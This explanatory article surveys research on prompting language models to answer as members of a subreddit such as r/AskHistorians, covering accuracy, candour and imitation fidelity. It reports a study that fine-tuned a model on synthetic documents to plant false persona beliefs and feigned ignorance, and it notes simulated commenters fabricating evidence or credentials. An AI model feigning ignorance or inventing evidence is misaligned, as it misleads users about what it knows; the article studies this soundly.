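# Prompting language models to answer as members of an online community: effects on accuracy and candour

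## Asking a language model to answer as a member of a subreddit

A community persona prompt is an instruction to a language model to answer as a member of a named online community, usually a subreddit (a topic-based forum on Reddit). A user might tell the model to answer as a regular of r/AskHistorians, paste in that forum's rules, and then ask about ancient Rome. The reply will probably read differently from one the same model writes without the instruction. It is harder to find out whether the reply is also more likely to be correct, and whether it discloses the limits of the model's knowledge.

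A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. That text usually includes a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and gives instructions that apply to all of it. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a given kind of person (a tax lawyer, a sceptical reviewer), and a user can put it in the system prompt or in an ordinary message. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), a paper on training models to hold a persona, describes the intuition that a role supplies context, which leads the model to use more relevant knowledge. The paper also calls persona prompting under-studied and observes that most experiments combine the persona with other detailed instructions. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of the persona itself, especially with subreddits,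 where the role tends to come with a page of rules.

### Subreddits and their rules

Reddit has more than 125,000 active subreddits, according to *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), a study of automated moderation. Users start threads, comment on them, and vote each contribution up or down, and the votes largely determine what other readers see. Paid administrators run the site as a whole. Within each subreddit, a team of volunteer moderators has wide freedom to set rules, remove posts and ban people (*Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, 2026). A rule consists of a short title and a longer description. For instance, r/Minecraft has a rule titled "Keep self-promotion to a minimum", whose description adds that moderators may remove posts at their discretion and that new users face limits on outside links.

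*Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), which covers thousands of subreddits, found that the median subreddit has seven rules and that 95% have between two and fourteen. More subreddits have at least one rule that forbids something (87%) than at least one that asks for something (70%). Moderators also tend to add rules after an incident shows the need for them. The rules a person copies into a prompt therefore largely reflect past problems, and may not describe what a good contribution looks like.

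r/AskHistorians, a question-and-answer forum about history, is stricter and more explicit than most. Its stated aim, which Perspectives on History (2016), the American Historical Association's magazine, quoted in an article by Sadie Bergen, is to provide "serious, academic-level answers". The fullest account of how the forum works comes from Gilbert (2020), in *I run the world’s largest historical outreach project*, who interviewed moderators and members and read the complete comment log of one very popular thread. In the short version of the rules as they stood in 2020, answers had to be "Original, In-Depth and Comprehensive". Writers had to "Provide Primary and Secondary Sources If Asked", and tertiary sources such as Wikipedia did not count. Jokes, anecdotes and digressions were out.

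That short list does not mention speculation, although one moderator told Gilbert that the team deletes comments that are "low effort, or speculative". The forum's wiki explains each rule at much greater length. A user who pastes in only the short list therefore tells the model nothing about guessing, which is perhaps what the user most wanted to prevent.

### Written rules and actual practice

A community's written rules can differ from its actual practice, which is what members post and upvote. Gilbert similarly distinguishes rules, which moderators enforce with removals and bans, from norms, which other users enforce with downvotes. r/AskHistorians has examples of most of the ways practice can differ from written rules.

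Sources are the simplest case. The rule requires them only on request, but many contributors supply them unasked. A model would include sources in its first answer if it imitated the better contributors, but not if it followed the rule to the letter.

Asking a model to answer as a member of a subreddit doesn't specify which members it should imitate. In the r/AskHistorians thread that Gilbert studied, users left 723 comments, and only 39 remained after moderation. At one point a moderator counted 594 comments, of which 534 asked or complained about the missing ones. Anyone who wants a model to imitate "the community" presumably means the surviving 39, not the typical comment. Upvotes don't reliably identify the best answers either. One contributor described seeing what he considered a C-minus answer collect 30 or 40 votes before he could post a better one, which 8 or 10 people then saw.

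The Outline's *A Good Place* describes popular questions on the forum that stay unanswered because the alternative, in a moderator's words, would be "unfounded speculation, shallowness, and of course, inaccuracy". Such questions are uncommon. A moderator who checked the top 50 posts of each month over two years found an average response rate of 96%. Still, a human member who does not know the answer can scroll past, while a persona prompt requests a reply from one simulated member. The model is therefore least likely to give no answer, even though that would be the most authentic response when a member would not know the answer.

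Goyal and colleagues asked models to predict which comments moderators had removed, and scored them out of 100, counting both missed removals and false alarms. On r/AskHistorians, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 38.2, while a much smaller model further trained (fine-tuned) on the forum's own past decisions scored 76.9. The gap was narrower on r/AskReddit, a general forum for open-ended questions, at 51.5 against 62.5. The comments date from 2016 and 2017 and newer models may do better, but the result suggests that, without examples, a general model misses a good deal of how moderation works on r/AskHistorians, the stricter forum.

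Casual communities may have less distinctive practice for a model to imitate. Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, treated each user's comments as a mixture of the subreddit's own vocabulary and vocabulary from other subreddits the user had visited. Across 112 communities, this mixture predicted unseen comments modestly better than assuming that everyone fully adopts the local language, and far better than assuming that nobody does. The researchers also looked more closely at nine subreddits, which they sorted in advance by how much conformity they expected. They put r/AskHistorians in the high group and r/AskReddit and r/CasualConversation in the low one. In general, users conformed more in communities with narrow topics and strict moderation. The study did not test prompts, but its findings suggest that "a member of r/AskHistorians"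 is a fairly definite role, much more so than "a member of r/CasualConversation".

Two forums can also share a subject but differ in almost everything else. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) includes an interview with a moderator who described two communities with overlapping subjects. The rules of one created a "rigorous environment", while the rules of the other kept discussion "as open as humanly possible", partly to set it apart from the first.

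### The four parts of the prompt

What people call "the subreddit prompt" can contain up to four separate things.

The first part is the community's name, which can help on its own only if the model already learned something about that community in training. *Handle with CARE* (2026), which tests whether models can reproduce how subreddits react to news articles, isolates this part fairly cleanly. One version of its prompt gives only the article, another adds the subreddit's name, and a further version adds the subreddit's official self-description and requires the model to reason about the community's values before it comments.

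Naming a subreddit in a prompt is separate from telling the model that it is a member, and a user can do either without the other. *VASTU* (2026) names a subreddit and asks the model, in the role of an expert on online communities, whether a given comment would reach the top 5% by upvotes. *STEER-BENCH* (2025) tells the model that it is "a representative" of the subreddit, whose answers should reflect the members' perspectives, language and norms. The model is then answering as someone with a personal history, and it may start to make up details of that history.

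"Member" is also vague. Gilbert reports a 2016 census of r/AskHistorians, with 3,893 responses, in which only 20% of respondents had a history degree or were studying for one. The people whose answers made the forum's reputation are disproportionately "flaired" users, who earn a label beside their names by showing the moderators several good answers. Someone who asks a model to answer as "a member" almost certainly means a flaired user, but the model has to infer this unless the prompt says so.

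The third part is the written rules. Unlike with the name and the claim, a model can follow the rules without knowing anything about the community, and a user can supply them without asking the model to play a role.

Finally, a prompt can include example comments, which show directly how members comment. The user chooses which to include, such as the highest-voted answers, those moderators did not remove, or comments from an ordinary afternoon. One version of the *STEER-BENCH* prompt includes example answers along with the subreddit's name.

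When all four go in together and the answer improves, nobody can tell from that answer which of them did the work.

### Why people write such prompts

Some users ask a model to answer as a member of a subreddit because they want better-supported answers. r/AskHistorians is known for depth and references, and a user may hope that mentioning its name and rules will bring some of both to the model's answer. Others want a different style, since assistant models write in a recognisably polite and rather bland way, and a forum voice can change that. Simulated members can also help designers plan a forum. The research tool Social Simulacra filled planned forums with them so that designers could see how a community might behave before it opened.

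In *Virtual Comments*, the essayist Gwern makes the most developed case for a third motive, getting criticism of a draft. The proposal grew out of conversations in August 2024 about LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI. An author would submit a draft, and a model would comment on it in the manner of particular LessWrong users, whose writing is in the training text of almost every large model. Gwern argues that feedback from a generic assistant tends to be flattering and obvious, whereas a simulated forum regular might at least raise an objection. The model would ideally train on the site's whole archive, including each comment's karma (its score from other users' votes). It would write comments and predict the karma of each, and the system would discard those with low predictions before the author saw them. The remaining comments would disappear when the author published the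 piece.

Gwern also reports that this can lead a model to invent evidence. High-scoring comments on LessWrong often contain strong evidence, such as a citation or a first-hand trial, so a model that aims for a high score will claim to have such evidence whether or not it exists. In Gwern's example, a simulated "Gwern" replies to a brand-new idea with "I've tried x over 100× and it never worked!" The comment would deserve its votes if it were true, but the model can't check the claim, which is almost certainly false. The problem extends well beyond LessWrong, because the communities people most want to imitate for their rigour are the ones where good contributions are full of specific evidence.

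### An example: Roman soldiers and salt

One example is the question "Were Roman soldiers paid in salt?" They were not, and the ancient-history blog Kiwi Hellenist (2017) reviews the evidence. No ancient source says that soldiers received salt as pay, although the English word "salary" comes from the Latin *salarium*, which appears to be related to *sal*, salt. Pliny the Elder, usually cited for the claim (*Natural History* 31.89), says only that salt is connected with public office and service abroad and that the word *salarium* comes from this connection. A milder story, that soldiers got a cash allowance for buying salt, is a conjecture by the compilers of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Latin dictionaries. Nobody knows how *salarium* got its meaning.

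The price of salt also makes salt wages look odd. Based on figures from Livy and Polybius, a Roman pound of salt (about 330 grams) cost a twentieth of a foot-soldier's daily pay, so a day's wage in salt would have weighed more than six kilograms. Scholars who reconstruct the army's pay scales, as in *Roman army pay scales revisited*, work with sums of money, although according to that chapter soldiers also received substantial supplements in kind by the fourth century.

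The three answers that follow are constructed for illustration. No model produced them. The bare model, with no persona, might write:

> No, there is no good evidence for this. The word "salary" is related to the Latin word for salt, which is probably where the idea comes from, but Roman soldiers received their pay in money.

With an r/AskHistorians persona and the forum's rules, it might write:

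> No surviving source describes Roman soldiers being paid in salt. The claim is based on Pliny the Elder (*Natural History* 31.89), who links the word *salarium* to salt but does not describe anyone receiving salt as wages. The "salt money" explanation in older Latin dictionaries is a guess by their compilers. Regular pay, the *stipendium*, was money, though late Roman soldiers also received supplements in kind. Nobody knows how *salarium* came to mean an allowance.

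And as a member of an imaginary history forum that welcomes jokes:

> Payday in the legion, hold out your helmet. No, they got coins. Blame the word "salary" and some very confident dictionaries.

All three are right on the main point. They differ in how much they let a reader check.

### Four ways to judge an answer

Fidelity is how closely the model's output matches what the real community would write. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. Candour is saying what one believes, admitting what one does not know, and not misleading people about who is speaking.

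An answer can do well on one of these and badly on another. The joke answer is accurate, but r/AskHistorians moderators would delete it. If the second answer above said instead that "Pliny records that a soldier's pay was originally salt", it would be false but almost as faithful to the subreddit, because the tone, length and reference would stay the same and a casual reader would notice nothing wrong. A model could plausibly make this error. Kiwi Hellenist found almost the same sentence on Wikipedia as a supposed quotation from Pliny, and found that many books had repeated it, so it is very likely in the text that models learn from.

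An answer can get every historical fact right and still lack candour. If the second answer opened with "I have taught Roman military history for fifteen years", what it said about salt would stay the same, but the claim about the speaker would be false. Whether it misleads a reader depends on whether they know the model is playing a role. Calibration can only be judged across a set of answers. For example, a model that states 90% confidence in each of a hundred answers but gets only sixty right is badly calibrated.

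### How little anyone has measured

Most research on community personas measures how faithfully a model imitates the community. No published study appears to test how accurately a model answers factual questions as a member of a named subreddit, with that subreddit's rules in the prompt. The closest studies each cover only part of this setup.

| Work | What the prompt supplies | Standard of comparison |
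|---|---|---|
| *Handle with CARE* | Subreddit name; in one version, its self-description | Real comments from that subreddit |
| *STEER-BENCH* | Subreddit name and a claim to represent it; in one version, example answers | The multiple-choice option that best fits the community |
| *VASTU* | Subreddit name and description | Which comments the community upvoted most |
| Gao and colleagues | Historian role and written standards, no community | Criteria that historians wrote for each question |

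Only the last of these measures something close to accuracy. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, put 400 expert questions about the Chinese imperial examinations to 18 models. One of their prompts closely resembles an r/AskHistorians persona but doesn't mention the subreddit. It casts the model as a senior historian and requires exact dates and places, an account of scholarly disagreements, and no conjecture. The seven closed-source models averaged 23.1 out of 100 under this prompt, against 19.9 under a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. They did about as well under a prompt that set out a what-why-when framework, averaging 23.8. Another model judged the answers, giving weighted points on the historians' criteria and deducting penalties for errors, so the scores are not simply the share of correct answers.

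The same seven models average about 17.7 in the paper's main results, which use its standard prompt. By that comparison, the historian prompt would be a clear improvement, but Gao and colleagues do not make the comparison, and it is valid only if both runs used the same questions and scoring. It also could not separate the effect of the role from that of the standards, because the historian prompt includes both. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas made models less accurate on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

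## Why naming a community changes what a model writes

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. It learns these probabilities in pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, from text that includes forum threads. Once the model has trained on enough threads, the words "posted in r/legaladvice" make "lease" and "small claims" more likely to appear afterwards, and marathon times less likely. Researchers use the term "conditioning" for changing what a model is likely to write by changing the text that comes before. A community's name has this effect in the same way as any other earlier text.

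Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe human writing as a mixture of speakers. In slightly simplified notation:

p(reply | context) = Σ p(speaker | context) × p(reply | speaker, context)

The probability of a reply is the average of how likely each possible speaker is to write it, weighted by how likely that speaker is in the context. "Speaker" here includes the person's beliefs, mood and goals. A base model, which has only been pre-trained, approximates this weighted average. When the context is vague, many speakers are plausible and the replies vary widely. Naming a subreddit shifts the weight towards people who post there, so the replies take on their vocabulary, the way they use sources and make guesses, and possibly their mistakes.

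### Training with source labels

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) built this idea into training. It trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), small by current standards, on text in which each stretch began with a "control code" naming its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or one of 45 subreddits. The model therefore learned the probability of a text given its code, p(text | code), and a user could later choose the code. When the text began "My neighbor is", the model's continuation complained about a jerk next door under the r/relationships code and described a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under the r/legaladvice code.

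They also ran the model in reverse to find which codes made a given sentence most probable. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three were r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Without the full stop, r/conspiracy dropped out of the top three and r/eli5 (short for "Explain like I'm five") came first. r/science was also in the top three for "Global warming is a real phenomenon." Keskar and colleagues caution that the model cannot tell whether a statement is true or false, and learns only which statements go with which sources. A label can therefore make answers more accurate only if the training text that carried it is more accurate.

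Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, returned to source labels as a way to train models on less data. For the first 90% of training, they put the web address of each document's source before its text. They dropped the addresses for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched one trained conventionally on 50% more data.

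Naming a source in the prompt also changed how often this model was right. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 54.7% with no web address before the question. It scored 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an imageboard known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com. This is good evidence that a source's name can by itself raise or lower accuracy, at least in a model trained on documents preceded by such names.

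Conventional training discards those labels, so a model learns about r/AskHistorians only from text that mentions it by name. When the same researchers gave a conventionally trained model a suitable address for each of ten tests, its average score rose from 55.7% to 55.8%. The comparison is a little unfair because they had made up some of the addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, and there is no particular reason for a conventional model to respond to those. But Wikipedia's real address did make the conventional model's writing less toxic, so naming a source may change such a model's tone more easily than its test scores.

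Later studies found smaller effects on accuracy. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, confirmed that web addresses speed up training, but could not reproduce the results of the earlier method. Giving their model a fitting address at test time raised its average over nine tests from 47.8% to 48.3%. They trained another model with a quality score in front of each document, and putting the top score in front of the test questions raised its average from 46.6% to 47.0%. Labels for topic and format effectively steered what the models wrote.

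Specific labels seem to work better than broad ones. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that quality scores sped up training only when they were finely divided. A subreddit's name is more specific than "an expert", but this finding concerns training and may not carry over to prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), which used artificial grammars, found that training with labels left models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt.

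### What assistant training changes

Chat models have also been through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar view, in which developers shape this character from fragments of many speakers. If that is right, a chat model given a persona prompt starts out most likely to write as one helpful, careful speaker, rather than starting from the broad mixture of voices on the web.

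In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found signs of this inside three open models. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, recorded its internal activity, and looked for the main direction along which the roles differed. The default assistant was almost at one end of that direction. The roles most similar to it included generalist, interpreter, teacher and reviewer, and the most similar traits included calm, methodical and conscientious. Fools, pirates and comedians were among the least similar. When given a role near the assistant's end, such as lawyer, the models typically did the job while still calling themselves an AI.

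That study included no redditor personas, but a good r/AskHistorians contributor presumably belongs near the reviewers and teachers, and a regular on a joke forum near the comedians. If so, a model prompted to answer as an r/AskHistorians contributor would need to change its usual assistant voice only a little.

Post-training also teaches the model to follow instructions, and a persona prompt looks like an instruction. A base model that sees the top of a forum thread continues the thread, while an assistant told that it is a member of the forum tends to treat this as a task and make its membership obvious. In a travel-planning dialogue from Kang and colleagues, the simulated customer had a private list of preferences that included outdoor seating and caution about COVID. When the other party opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the human and the base model replied that they were fine,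 but the instruction-tuned model asked straight away for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, instruction-tuned models expressed three to seven times as many of their assigned preferences per message as humans or base models did.

A model given a pasted list of subreddit rules may also write an answer that conspicuously follows every rule, including those a real member would follow without drawing attention to them.

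### Selection or presentation

There are two accounts of how naming a community in a prompt affects the facts in an answer. On the selection account, the name leads the model to draw on a different part of what it learned, including the group's errors. On the presentation account, the model gives the same answer it would have given without the name, and only the wording changes.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) presents the best-developed version of the selection account, the truthful persona hypothesis. Reliable sources on the web tend to share other features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can learn to group these sources, infer from a prompt whether the writer belongs to the group, and answer accordingly.

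Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, at first gave truthful answers to 39% of test questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Fine-tuning it on truthful answers to other questions from the set raised the figure to 74%, while fine-tuning it on false answers lowered it to 10%. The fine-tuning questions had no factual connection to the test questions, so Alpaca must already have had many of the right answers available.

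In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained a tiny model on equations from invented writers. Some writers mostly used the correct meaning of each operator and others mostly used a wrong one, so the same expression could equal 5 or 1. Just before the model answered, a simple classifier could recover both the right and the wrong result from its internal activity, regardless of the writer. The model had apparently computed both and then output the one that matched the writer. However, each equation was explicitly tagged with its writer, unlike ordinary text. The researchers also don't know which features mark the truthful group, and they allow that these may be superficial, in which case a scholarly tone might be enough to place a writer in that group.

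Models' difficulty in playing someone who knows less than they do supports the presentation account. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving* (2026), models acted as students with a particular misconception and then received feedback. The stronger models usually switched to the correct answer even when the feedback addressed a different misconception, because they had solved the problem afresh. Kang and colleagues likewise report that both base models and assistants struggle to "unknow" things for a persona, but that base models do reproduce many typical human errors, though less often than people make them. The selection account may therefore describe base models better than assistants.

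The accounts make different predictions. For example, a model might be asked to answer as a member of a forum whose regulars like to repeat that Rome paid its soldiers in salt. If the selection account is right, the model will sometimes repeat the story, and its accuracy across many questions will move towards the forum's own, up or down. If the presentation account is right, the model will reject the story in the forum's voice and get about as many questions wrong as it does without the prompt, mostly the same ones.

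A single wrong answer from a persona doesn't show whether the model is playing the role or doesn't know the right answer. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. One can test a model by asking it the same question several times without the persona. If those answers are right and the persona keeps repeating a myth popular on the forum, the error comes from the persona.

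### A toy mixture

An example with invented numbers shows how selection would affect accuracy. Suppose a model learned from careful text that is right 90% of the time and casual text that is right 70% of the time. If a prompt puts a share *w* of the weight on careful text, the expected accuracy is 0.9*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*).

| Situation | Careful | Casual | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no community named | 50% | 50% | 80% |
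| Careful community named | 90% | 10% | 88% |
| Assistant, no community named | 95% | 5% | 89% |
| Casual community named | 20% | 80% | 74% |

Naming the careful community raises the base model's score by eight points. It would lower the assistant's score by one point, from 89%, because the assistant already draws more heavily on careful text than the community's name would make it. Even a prompt that removed casual text altogether would raise the assistant only to 90%, while naming the casual community would lower its score by fifteen points. A persona could therefore lower the assistant's score far more than raise it. On the presentation account, the assistant would stay at 89% whichever community the prompt named.

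The calculation assumes that careful text is equally reliable on every subject. If a specialist forum were right 97% of the time on its own subject, naming it could lift the assistant above 90% on that subject. A gain is therefore most plausible when the question matches the forum. The starting point also matters in the earlier experiments. Alpaca, at 39% truthful, had plenty of room to improve, and the metadata study by Gao and colleagues did not look at how source labels interact with post-training.

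### Does an assistant reproduce its persona's errors?

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona*, a research note, directly tests whether Qwen3-32B, an open chat model from Alibaba, makes the mistakes it predicts its own persona, "Qwen3", would make. The researchers wrote about 20,000 synthetic documents saying that Qwen3 holds a certain belief, for instance that a particular enzyme does not need lipoic acid, and that this belief is false. They fine-tuned the model on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages. None of the synthetic documents showed Qwen3 making the mistake.

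They then asked the model 16 questions, half about what Qwen3 believes and half about the fact itself, under five conditions. One system prompt told the model that it was Qwen, another did so at length, a third asked it to role-play Qwen, and a fourth called it Claude (Anthropic's assistant). The fifth condition had no system prompt.

Under every prompt, the model reported that Qwen3 had the false belief. It stated the falsehood as fact more often when the prompt called it Qwen, and most often when the prompt asked for role-play. The effect was moderate and held for most of the harmless errors tested. It was much weaker for errors that could hurt someone, such as a false reassurance about a toxic nickel compound. When the model reasoned before answering, the falsehood took more than 3,000 training steps to appear, compared with about 500 without reasoning.

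In a related test of feigned ignorance, the researchers taught the model facts from 2025 and also that Qwen3's knowledge stops in October 2024. The model declined to answer questions about those facts 17% of the time when role-playing Qwen, 5% when simply told that it was Qwen, and never without a system prompt.

The researchers had expected a stronger effect and call the result negative. They conclude that the model mostly behaves as Qwen3 itself, with some tendency to predict what Qwen3 would do. They also think the model very plausibly treated even the plain "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a role. That matters less for a community persona, which is openly such an instruction. The role-play prompt is therefore the closest comparison, and by that comparison some selection survives assistant training, mainly for harmless errors.

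The effect disappeared when the researchers put the documents in the conversation instead of fine-tuning the model on them. The model then accepted that Qwen3 had the false belief but did not adopt it. Similarly, describing a forum's false beliefs in a prompt would probably not make a model repeat them. A community's name might instead bring out errors that its members stated as fact in the training text, often without being corrected. The experiment did not test such errors.

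## How closely the imitation matches the community

A model can match a community's surface style, such as vocabulary, formality and sentence form. It can also match the community's typical attitudes, including how often members are sarcastic or hopeful. Matching how members respond to a particular post is harder, because a forum that usually jokes about new phones may be furious about one of them. Prompts that name a community tend to improve the match to typical attitudes but help much less with responses to particular posts.

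### Passing as real

In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of whether people could tell generated community conversations from real ones. They chose 50 subreddits that opened on or after the release date of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, so the model could not have seen them in training. They gave GPT-3 each subreddit's stated goal and rules, added short invented personas for the members, and had it write conversations. Judges then saw one real and one generated conversation from the same subreddit and had to pick the real one. They picked wrongly in 41% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

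The prompt turned each rule into a description of the comment that followed, such as "NOT trolling, NOT incivility". When the researchers left out the goal and rules, judges picked wrongly in only 21% of pairs, and the conversations were often generic or off topic. A community's written description can therefore make an imitation much more convincing, at least when the model has no other knowledge of the community.

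Passing as real is a weak test of fidelity, though. The judges were paid crowdworkers with no particular connection to the subreddits, who were asked to look at only about 20 posts from each beforehand. They also picked wrongly in 32% of pairs when other crowdworkers had written the fake conversations from the same goal and rules. The result shows that GPT-3 could write what an outsider would expect to find on such a forum, but a regular member might have immediately recognized the language as wrong for the community.

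Judges who see one conversation at a time also can't tell whether an imitation produces some kinds of conversation too often or too rarely. If every generated thread ended in polite agreement, each might pass on its own. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 month-long simulations of a technology forum on Voat, a Reddit-like site, with 30 real months. The topics matched almost completely, but the simulated posts that opened threads were much more toxic than the real ones, and the simulated comments were less toxic. The researchers had assigned each simulated member a political leaning and a tendency to toxicity, which a prompt that only names a forum does not do.

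### Surface style

Sentence form and formality seem fairly easy to copy. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied r/science using Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from 2023, now several generations old. They gave the model a user's earlier comments and a thread, and asked it to write that user's comment in the thread. They then used automatic classifiers to compare the result with the user's actual comment.

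The imitation and the real comment were both questions or both statements about 91% of the time, and they matched in formality about 74% of the time. When the real comment clearly expressed an emotion, the imitation expressed the same one only about 60% of the time. Gemini understated joy, overstated anger, and wrote more formally than the users did.

These figures probably overstate a little how well the model imitates users. Most comments on a science forum are presumably statements, so a model that ignored the user's history and always wrote statements might also score well. The model also imitated individual users with their own comments in the prompt, which give much more information than a subreddit's name.

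### Typical attitudes and particular posts

*Handle with CARE* is the most informative study of community personas so far because it measures both a community's typical attitudes and its responses to particular posts on the same data. It covers 207 subreddits and 2,166 news articles from 2020 that mention COVID-19. For each post that linked to an article, the researchers kept up to five of the most upvoted direct replies, for a total of 9,947 real reactions. Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wrote one comment per post under each of three prompts.

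The first of the three prompts contained only the article, the second added the subreddit's name, and the third also added the subreddit's description of itself and a required reasoning step. The second and third included an instruction to write as if the model were a member of the subreddit, so no prompt gave the name without the role. None included the subreddit's rules.

OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the tone of every comment, real or simulated, with a single adjective. Three people checked a sample of 207 labels and accepted about 96% of them. The researchers sorted the 362 adjectives into 141 groups of near-synonyms and classed each as positive, negative or neutral/mixed in attitude.

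The first test was of whole communities. It checked whether the simulated comments ranked the 207 subreddits in roughly the right order, both by average attitude and by how much attitudes varied. Adding the subreddit's name improved the ranking, dramatically for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding the description and the reasoning as well gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its best result but made 3.1 Pro slightly worse. By this measure, the models had learned which communities were gloomy and which were cheerful.

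Matches to individual posts barely changed. Each cell in the table below gives the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Gemini 3.1 Pro second. An attitude match means the simulated comment had the same attitude as the community's overall reaction to that post. A tone match means its tone was in the same group as that of at least one real comment.

| Prompt | Attitude match | Tone match | Sarcastic comments |
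|---|---|---|---|
| No community | 63% / 59% | 41% / 36% | 37% / 35% |
| Subreddit name | 62% / 63% | 40% / 42% | 30% / 28% |
| Name, self-description and reasoning | 60% / 62% | 37% / 38% | 22% / 23% |
| Real comments | – | – | 22% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the name, but mainly because it did poorly without it. With the name, it did about as well as 2.5 Pro had without one.

The attitude scores also had little room to rise. When the researchers used the most upvoted real comment as the prediction, its attitude matched the community's overall reaction only 68% of the time, so a score of 62% is not far below what one well-chosen comment achieves. Tone is the better evidence of failure, because the models matched less than half the time even though a match with any one of up to five real comments was enough. A randomly chosen tone matched 40% of the time.

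The sarcasm results show that a model can match a community's overall profile more closely without predicting individual replies any better. With no community in the prompt, both models were sarcastic far too often. With the fullest prompt, they were sarcastic almost exactly as often as real users, but they matched the tone of individual replies less often than when the prompt gave only the community's name. The researchers suspect that the models had learned how much sarcasm to produce overall, but not which stories would provoke it. A model that was sarcastic at random could match the overall rate exactly, but only about one in five of its sarcastic comments would coincide with a sarcastic reply from a real user.

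Under every prompt, both models were also more negative than the real commenters, except on posts that a community had received badly, where their average error in attitude was close to zero. Naming the community in the prompt reduced the excess negativity by about two-fifths for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by a third for 2.5 Pro. Jain and colleagues similarly found that their model expressed too much anger when imitating r/science. All three models come from Google, and other developers' models may behave differently.

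The benefit varied across communities. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the name improved tone matching in 95 subreddits and worsened it in 75. For 2.5 Pro, the counts were 79 and 85. Some of this variation is surely noise, because each subreddit contributed only about ten posts, so one post can change its score by ten percentage points. If improvement and worsening were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 95 to 75 would occur about one time in seven.

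The effect of moving from the name to the fullest prompt is harder to attribute to chance. The match improved for 53 subreddits and worsened for 86 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and improved for 59 and worsened for 93 with 2.5 Pro. If gains and losses were equally likely, splits this uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred. The fullest prompt added the self-description and the reasoning together, so the study can't show which of them made the match worse. The researchers also declined to guess which types of community gain or lose, so a user can't know in advance whether a given subreddit's name will help.

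### Predicting what a community prefers

Another way to test a model's grasp of a community is to show it real replies and ask which one members liked best. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, did this with 17 models and 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit communities. The benchmark has four tasks:

- choose the reply that the community preferred;
- estimate how its preferences divided among the replies;
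- write a new reply in the community's manner;
- work out which community produced a given pattern of preferences.

In the first task, the models received a profile of the community and chose from an average of four replies, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Their accuracy ranged from 30% to 40%, with DeepSeek-V3 highest at 40%, GPT-4o at 39% and Grok-4 at 37%. The replies were deliberately varied in popularity and emotional tone, which should have made the choice easier than one between near-identical comments. Stronger models have appeared since, but this is a poor result for models given a description of the community.

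GPT-4o did much better at naming the community, with 84% accuracy, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the preference pattern and left only the text. It apparently recognised communities by what they talked about, which is much easier than identifying what they reward.

Writing like a member of a community also turned out to be partly separate from knowing which replies the community prefers. Three language models, including GPT-4o, compared the written replies in pairs. They rated GLM-4-9B well above Qwen2.5-72B, a model about eight times its size, at sounding like the community, although GLM picked the community's preferred reply less often (33% against 37%).

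*VASTU* reports similar difficulty in predicting upvotes across 15 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians. Its main measure is roughly the chance that a model rates a highly upvoted comment above a less popular one, so random guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 58% from the comment alone, 61% with the subreddit's name and description, and 62% when it could also read the comment being answered. Much smaller models trained on each community's votes averaged 74%.

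With a simple prompt, the general models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued. GPT-4o's errors suggest a reason, since it often treated more effort as better and rejected short, witty or casually profane comments as low-effort or unprofessional. The study tested whether models recognise good comments and did not have them write any, but a model that judges comments this way would probably write longer and more earnest ones than members of a casual forum like.

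### Names, descriptions and examples

Lin and Wei compared community profiles made of basic subreddit information, a written summary, and raw conversations. Models given richer profiles consistently made better predictions, and raw conversations worked best. This fits the gap between written rules and actual practice, since conversations contain habits that nobody has written down as rules. The models also did worse on communities with fewer subscribers, presumably because their training data included less text from those communities.

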